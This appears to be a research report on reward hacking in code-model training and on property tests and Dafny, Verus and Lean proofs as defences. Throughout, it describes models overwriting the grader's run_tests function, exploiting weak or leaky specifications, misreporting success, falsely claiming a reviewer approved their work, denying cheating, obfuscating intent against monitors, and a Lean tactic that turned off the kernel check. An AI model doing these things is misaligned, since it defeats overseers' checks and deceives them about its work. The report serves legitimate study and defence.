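A developer can use a detector during training to change what the model learns. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* tested this with Qwen3-4B on a set of LeetCode problems. The grader checks each program by calling a function named in the prompt, `run_tests`. If the model's answer defines its own `run_tests`, that function replaces the real one and can pass any program.

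Before training, Qwen3-4B did this in 0.09% of its attempts. With GRPO, it learned the hack in about 80 to 100 steps. By the end of training, 79% of its answers to new problems passed only because of the replaced function. Another 14% were correct but replaced the function anyway. The same training without the loophole produced almost no hacking. EleutherAI had found that Qwen 3 models hardly learned to hack through reinforcement learning, but its problems had many different flaws, whereas here one hack worked on every problem.

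The researchers compared two ways to use a detector. A penalty lowers the reward of each flagged attempt, and screening leaves flagged attempts out of the update. With a perfect detector based on the real tests, the final hacking rate was about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with screening. Both models solved more problems than the one trained without the loophole. This surprised the researchers, and they have no firm explanation for it.

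Hacking increased gradually under screening because correct programs that also replaced the function still earned the reward. The model therefore kept replacing the function, and some of those attempts became full hacks.

Screening is also more vulnerable to missed hacks. Suppose a detector misses one hack in ten. Under screening, the nine flagged hacks have no effect and the missed one earns a full reward, so training still reinforces hacking. With a penalty, training also discourages the nine flagged hacks. Across all the imperfect detectors, four screening runs ended with hacking rates above 20%, compared with one penalty run.

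In one screening run, the detector eventually flagged more than half of the attempts. This left few for updating the model, so the hacks the detector missed had more influence on it.

When a detector wrongly flags an honest program, a penalty does more harm than screening. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so the penalty discourages all of the good code in the program, while screening only loses the example. At equal detector accuracy, the screened models did about 2.3% better at coding than the penalized ones.

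Two of the detectors were realistic ones that did not have the real tests:

- A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, was only about 80% accurate during penalty training. Hacking nevertheless stayed near zero in every penalty run, though one screening run learned to hack.
- A judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read each program once without reasoning first. It caught 85% to 95% of the hacks but was only about 50% accurate overall, because it raised so many false alarms. As a penalty it still gave some protection against hacking, but the model learned noticeably less coding. With screening, two of its three runs learned to hack.

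Penalizing hacks flagged by a simulated detector with 90% accuracy worked less well than using the probe. Runs with the simulated detector averaged 15% hacking because one of them learned the hack. The probe may have done better because it also responds to early signs of a hack, but with only a few runs per setting, the difference could be chance. Accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing a detector because missed hacks and false alarms do different kinds of damage.

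The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which had nearly eliminated unprompted hacking in Countdown-Code. Here the results varied widely, and some runs still learned to hack almost completely.

### When the judge becomes a target

In the runs where hacking took hold, the detectors' accuracy fell by about 16 points during training. There were too few of these runs to show that Qwen3-4B had learned to evade detection, but training a model against a detector rewards evasion. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) showed that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can teach it to hide its intent while it continues to cheat.

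A developer who uses a judge to set the reward should therefore have it assess the code and commands, and keep any judge that reads the reasoning out of the reward, using it only for measurement. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a model can also learn to write hacks that look like legitimate code. The developer needs a check that does not affect the reward, such as held-out tests or a separate judge. Without one, training can look successful while it fails, as when Plesner and colleagues' small judge gave rising rewards to a model that was getting worse.

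Rejecting a hack may also do little good if other agents can still read it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, many of which worked in teams with a shared record of submissions. Of the teammates who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. Cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty shared record, where the rate was 70% among agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those whose earlier record had also been empty. These agents were not in training, but a training system that lets attempts share notes could have the same problem. Its developer should delete a detected hack from the notes, not just label it as rejected.

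### How often leading models cheat

The newest rates come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026 by Gray Swan, an AI safety company. Gray Swan ran 20 models as agents in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. It counts an agent as cheating if the agent tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). This definition is broader than passing tests with a wrong program. For example, one agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

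The table combines rates from the tracker with others reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
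| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Models from one developer can differ greatly, as the three Gemini models do. The low rates at the top are encouraging, but a model's rate depends heavily on the test. Roth and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on two older benchmarks as well as their own. It hacked at least 78% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench, where a program can pass only by hacking, and at most 2% of those in EvilGenie. In their own environment, its rate ranged from zero to 34.5%, depending on the instructions. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found rates from 0% to 13.9% for 13 models on tasks that require a series of tool calls.

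The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol and four other models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6%. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked. The Chinese report adds that reading the models' reasoning did not reveal every case either.

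Rates in everyday use seem to be lower. Transluce examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. Agents also made severe attempts to evade monitoring in about 2%, for example by falsely claiming that a review agent had approved their work.

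## Property tests and machine-checked proofs

Model judges and longer lists of tests leave most inputs unchecked. A property test checks whether a program follows a rule on many generated inputs, and a formal proof shows that a program follows the stated rules on every input. With either method, a wrong program can pass if the rules are incomplete.

### A sorting function and a thousand lists

An ordinary unit test for a sorting function contains one list and its expected result. A property test contains a rule that must hold for every list, and a generator that produces the lists:

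```python
for _ in range(1000):
    xs = random_list()
    ys = my_sort(xs)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))
```

The last line checks that no item is larger than the one after it. The test doesn't need expected results, so the developer doesn't need a reference solution. Special-casing is also much harder, because the lists change from run to run unless the developer fixes the random seed. One of the patches in Rajan's audit exploited a fixed seed.

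But a function that always returns an empty list passes all 1,000 checks, because an empty list is in order. A further rule excludes it by requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input:

```python
    assert Counter(ys) == Counter(xs)
```

`Counter` records how often each value occurs. A rule that compared only which values occur would accept a function that turns [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3].

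Only a correct sort follows both rules on every list, but the test tries only some lists. If a wrong function fails on a share *q* of generated lists, it passes *n* checks with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. A function that fails on 1% of generated lists has about a 0.004% chance of passing 1,000 checks, but one that fails on one in 10,000 has about a 90% chance. If the generator never makes a list longer than 50 items, a function whose only error is dropping the 51st item always passes.

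Language models can write property tests for real software. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, applied two systems that do this to ten programs, including databases and compilers, and filed 180 bug reports. Of these, 44 duplicated other people's reports. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the remaining 136. The other 71 may be awaiting review or false alarms. Tests that raise false alarms would penalise correct programs if used in training.

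*Option-GRPO* (2026) uses property tests as a training reward for code that calls unfamiliar software libraries. A program earns 0.1 if it parses but its imports fail, 0.3 if it crashes while running, 0.7 if its output has the expected type, and 1.0 if it passes the property tests. The method generates the tests automatically, mostly from the types declared in the library. The tests check properties such as the shape of the output and whether repeated runs give the same result.

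Rules this general are easy to satisfy. A sorting function that returned its input unchanged would keep the type and length and give the same answer every time. *Option-GRPO* therefore adds a reward for agreeing with the other attempts in the group, but this also rewards mistakes that most attempts share.

### From many inputs to all of them

For a formal proof, someone first writes the rules as a specification in a language that a machine can check. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the specification of the sorting function looks like this:

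```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

Each `ensures` line is a postcondition, a rule that the output must follow. The two lines contain the ordering rule and the rearrangement rule. A specification can also have preconditions, which limit the inputs it covers.

Dafny turns the program and its specification into logical statements called proof obligations, which must all be true, and an automatic solver tries to prove them. For loops, the solver usually needs to be given a loop invariant, a fact that remains true after every pass. For a simple sort, the invariant could be that the first *i* items are in order and none of them is larger than any later item. When *i* reaches the length of the list, the ordering rule follows.

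Verus works in a similar way for programs in Rust. In Lean, the author writes a more explicit proof, and a core program called the kernel checks every step.

Once the verifier accepts the proof, the program is guaranteed to follow the specified rules for lists of any length. But the specification can be incomplete, just as tests can. If the developer leaves out the rule that the output must be a rearrangement of the input, Dafny accepts a program that returns an empty list, and the proof is valid.

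### A reward for returning zero

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes a model that exploited this gap. Tan used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 618 programming tasks with Dafny specifications, with a reward of 1 for a verified program and 0.1 for one that compiled but did not verify. The model's average reward on other tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

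One of these tasks was to work out how to pack cowbells into boxes, but its only postcondition was `result >= 0`, so the model returned 0. Another was to find the remaining area of a farm, but the specification leaked the solution by including a helper function that calculated it. The model's program was correct, but it just called the helper.

The model had not tampered with anything. A check gave zero reward to any program that altered the specification or turned off verification. Tan found these cases by reading the outputs for five tasks, so it is unclear how much of the reward came from weak or leaky specifications.

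Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 Dafny tasks for difficulty, faithfulness to the written description and leakage of the solution, and kept 1,149. On these, the same 7-billion-parameter model reached an average reward of 0.247, which fell to 0.097 by the end of training. The filter also removed the easiest tasks, so the lower reward does not measure how much the model had cheated before.

A larger model did better when it could make up to four attempts and read the verifier's messages between them. It verified 5.4% of the held-out tasks before training and 31.1% after. Tan's summary gives the improvement as 9.7% to 31.1%, but 9.7% is the smaller model's final reward from the earlier run.

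Tan's tasks came from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which asks models to write both a program and its proof from a specification. Nine models had up to five attempts on most tasks.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The languages had different mixes of tasks, so the table does not reliably rank them. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Verus is harder partly because its proofs must handle numbers too large for the machine's integer types, and that models had been trained on Lean mainly for mathematics.

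They also inspected a small sample of the successes by hand. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications badly translated from another language. These programs met the specifications the model received, but many would not have done what the original task asked.

Leaks need a different remedy from weak rules. Bursuc and colleagues blocked some leaks with ghost functions, which Dafny and Verus allow in a specification but not in running code, so a program cannot call them to get the answer. For Lean, *WybeCoder* (2026) uses a model to check that each program is written as step-by-step instructions and does not reuse the definition in the specification.

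### When the model writes its own rules

The gap is wider if the model also writes the specification. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes making fine-tuning data by having a model write Rust programs along with their specifications and proofs, then keeping every program that Verus accepts. This filter alone cannot remove a program with an empty specification, because any program satisfies an empty specification.

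In Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), *Re:Form*, models received finished Dafny programs and had to write specifications for them. When the reward depended only on verification, more of the specifications passed, but they became weaker, because the model left out any rule that was hard to prove. Yan and colleagues then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference, which the verifier checks through two implications:

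- reference precondition ⇒ new precondition
- reference precondition ⇒ (new postcondition ⇒ reference postcondition)

The new specification must cover at least the same inputs as the reference and constrain the outputs at least as tightly. An empty specification fails because it places no constraints on the outputs. This requirement stopped the decline in quality but slightly reduced the number of verified specifications. However, the references came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and any weak ones are easy to match.

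Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, avoid the need for a strong reference. If *P* is the set of input-output pairs that a program can produce and *S* is the set that its specification allows, the verifier checks only that

*P* ⊆ *S*.

A weak specification makes *S* too large, which the verifier cannot detect. Huang and colleagues therefore run the program, change its outputs to wrong ones, and reward a verified specification for each wrong input-output pair it rejects. One of their examples is a function that returns the largest item in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. A specification that only requires the result to be at least as large as every item allows 100 as the answer for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5].

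In that example, a specification that has only this rule and covers only non-empty lists rejects one of four wrong pairs, so it scores 0.25. A specification that also requires the result to be in the list, and that covers empty lists but allows any result for them, scores 0.75.

This method compares the specification with the program, not with what the developer intended. If the program has a bug, the highest-scoring specification describes the bug exactly. The method is therefore suited to documenting trusted code, but it cannot show that new code does what the developer intended.

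### Training on specifications that the model cannot change

A developer can avoid some of these problems by fixing the specification in advance. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, gave models the specification and trained them to write the program and its proof. The model can run the verifier and revise its work over up to 20 turns. Its reward is

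score = weighted share of obligations proved + 2 if fully verified − 1 if the specification changed − 3 if the proof assumes what it should prove.

A complete, legitimate proof scores 3, and a partial one scores between 0 and 1. If the model weakens the specification, it loses the bonus as well, so it scores at most 0. A proof that relies on a forbidden assumption scores at most −2. The environment fixes the number of proof obligations before the attempt starts, so the model cannot raise its score by adding trivial ones.

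The table shows how often a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model produced a verified program. Nagini is a verifier for Python.

| Test tasks | Language or verifier | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, held-out tasks | Dafny | 66.1% | 93.5% |
| SWE-Proof, held-out tasks | Nagini | 56.3% | 100% |
| HumanEval-Dafny | Dafny | 67.9% | 92.4% |
| HumanEval-Nagini | Nagini | 40.7% | 54.4% |
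| HumanEval-Verus | Verus | 17.2% | 36.6% |

The model had not trained on any HumanEval tasks or on Verus, so what it learned was not specific to one benchmark. The held-out scores are slightly inflated because Ma and colleagues used the same tasks to choose the best checkpoint.

Partial credit made a large difference. Without it, when the reward was 1 for a verified program and 0 for anything else, the model reached only 71.0% on DafnyBench. Supervised fine-tuning on the benchmark's own solutions lowered its score to 53.2%. Ma and colleagues suggest that a model can learn from finished proofs what success looks like, but not how to repair a failed attempt.

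A trained model can also be small. *Eureka* (2026) reports that Goedel-Code-Prover, with 8 billion parameters, proved 68.8% of the tasks in VERINA, a Lean benchmark. General-purpose models proved at most 19.6% in 128 attempts, but the set-ups differed, so the comparison is rough.

These rewards prevent the model from changing the specification but do not make it stronger. If Ma and colleagues' training set contained a specification like the one for the cowbells, a program that returned 0 would earn the full reward.

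### Accepting a proof without checking it

A verifier can also accept a false proof if the developer sets it up carelessly. In Dafny, the line `assume false` makes the verifier accept anything, since every statement follows from a false one. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, for missing proofs and lets authors declare axioms, which it accepts without proof.

Such settings can change a result. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), one agent solved 100 tasks under the benchmark's rules, but only 89 when the researchers excluded proofs that used disallowed axioms.

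Rajan found a more direct bypass in Terminal-Bench 4.1. In a task that requires a Lean proof, the attacking model wrote a custom tactic (a small program that builds part of a proof) that turned off the kernel's type check. The grader accepted the proof without the final check that should have rejected it. Only an attacker that had read the grading code managed this, and Rajan's repaired grader rejects the proof.

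Careful developers run the final check where the model can't alter it. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a check in which the theorem must match the original byte for byte, the proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms, and Lean checks everything again in a clean copy of the project.

### What a proof costs

Proofs used to take too much work for most software. Yan and colleagues note that two computer scientists spent about 220 hours specifying 50 beginner-level programs, and that proving the operating-system kernel seL4 correct took about 20 person-years.

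Models have since made proofs of small programs easy to produce. When Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) introduced *VERINA*, OpenAI's o3 proved 4.9% of its 189 tasks in one attempt each. By October 2026, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, had used Claude Fable 5 with no extra training to prove, for all 189 tasks, either that the program meets its specification or that it does not. Some programs do not because the benchmark contains errors. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) counts 183 of the tasks as correct.

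Serbanuta and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to prove all 1,007 contest solutions in VeriContest, a Rust benchmark. The median proof cost $1.20 and took 3.4 minutes. A few months earlier, GPT-5.5 had proved 13.95% of them with Verus on the first attempt.

Larger or less tidy programs are still difficult. Ganguly and colleagues built a harder set from Rust programs translated into Lean, and proved 52.7% of 2,000 statements about them within 30 minutes per statement. Even these programs were single functions without hash tables or stored state, because the translation does not support them.

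### Which software has a specification

When proofs are this easy to produce, the main obstacle is writing a correct specification. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct program from the description 92% of the time but a correct specification only 48% of the time. Checking a specification also relies on ordinary tests. Serbanuta and colleagues restated all 1,007 VeriContest specifications for their own verifier, then confirmed 658 by checking that each one accepted correct input-output pairs and rejected altered ones. They could not check the rest this way, so they had a model review them, though in some groups it reviewed only a sample.

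Sorting has a short and complete specification, but most repository issues do not. SWE-Proof supplies specifications for the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Their median length is 117 lines, compared with 16 in DafnyBench. Each specification applies to a separate small program that models the required behaviour, not to the repository itself.

Ma and colleagues therefore still needed hidden tests when they also asked for a patch. Training raised the share of patches that passed these tests from 59.6% to 72.5%, while the share of fully verified model programs reached 88.1%. A proof about the model program evidently does not guarantee that the patch works.

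Property tests are easier to apply to such software because a useful rule can cover just one aspect of its behaviour. Without specifying the whole program, a developer can require that saving and reloading a file preserves its contents. However, a program can satisfy that rule and still be wrong in every other respect.

Specifications also often omit speed. The specification for `Sort` sets no limit on running time, so a program that tries every possible order of the list would pass. A developer who needs a fast program would still need timed tests.

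### A copied program has a valid proof

Both methods examine the finished program, not how the model produced it. If a model copies a correct sorting function from the project's Git history, the function still passes the property test, and Dafny still accepts a valid proof that it is correct.

Neither property tests nor machine-checked proofs check the reasoning that came before the program, so a rationalised example can pass a verifier as easily as it passes a test suite.

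The Lean kernel checks every step of the reasoning in a proof. But this reasoning is about why the program is correct, and a model can write it after copying the program. Serbanuta and colleagues, for example, gave their agents finished programs, and the agents only had to prove them correct.
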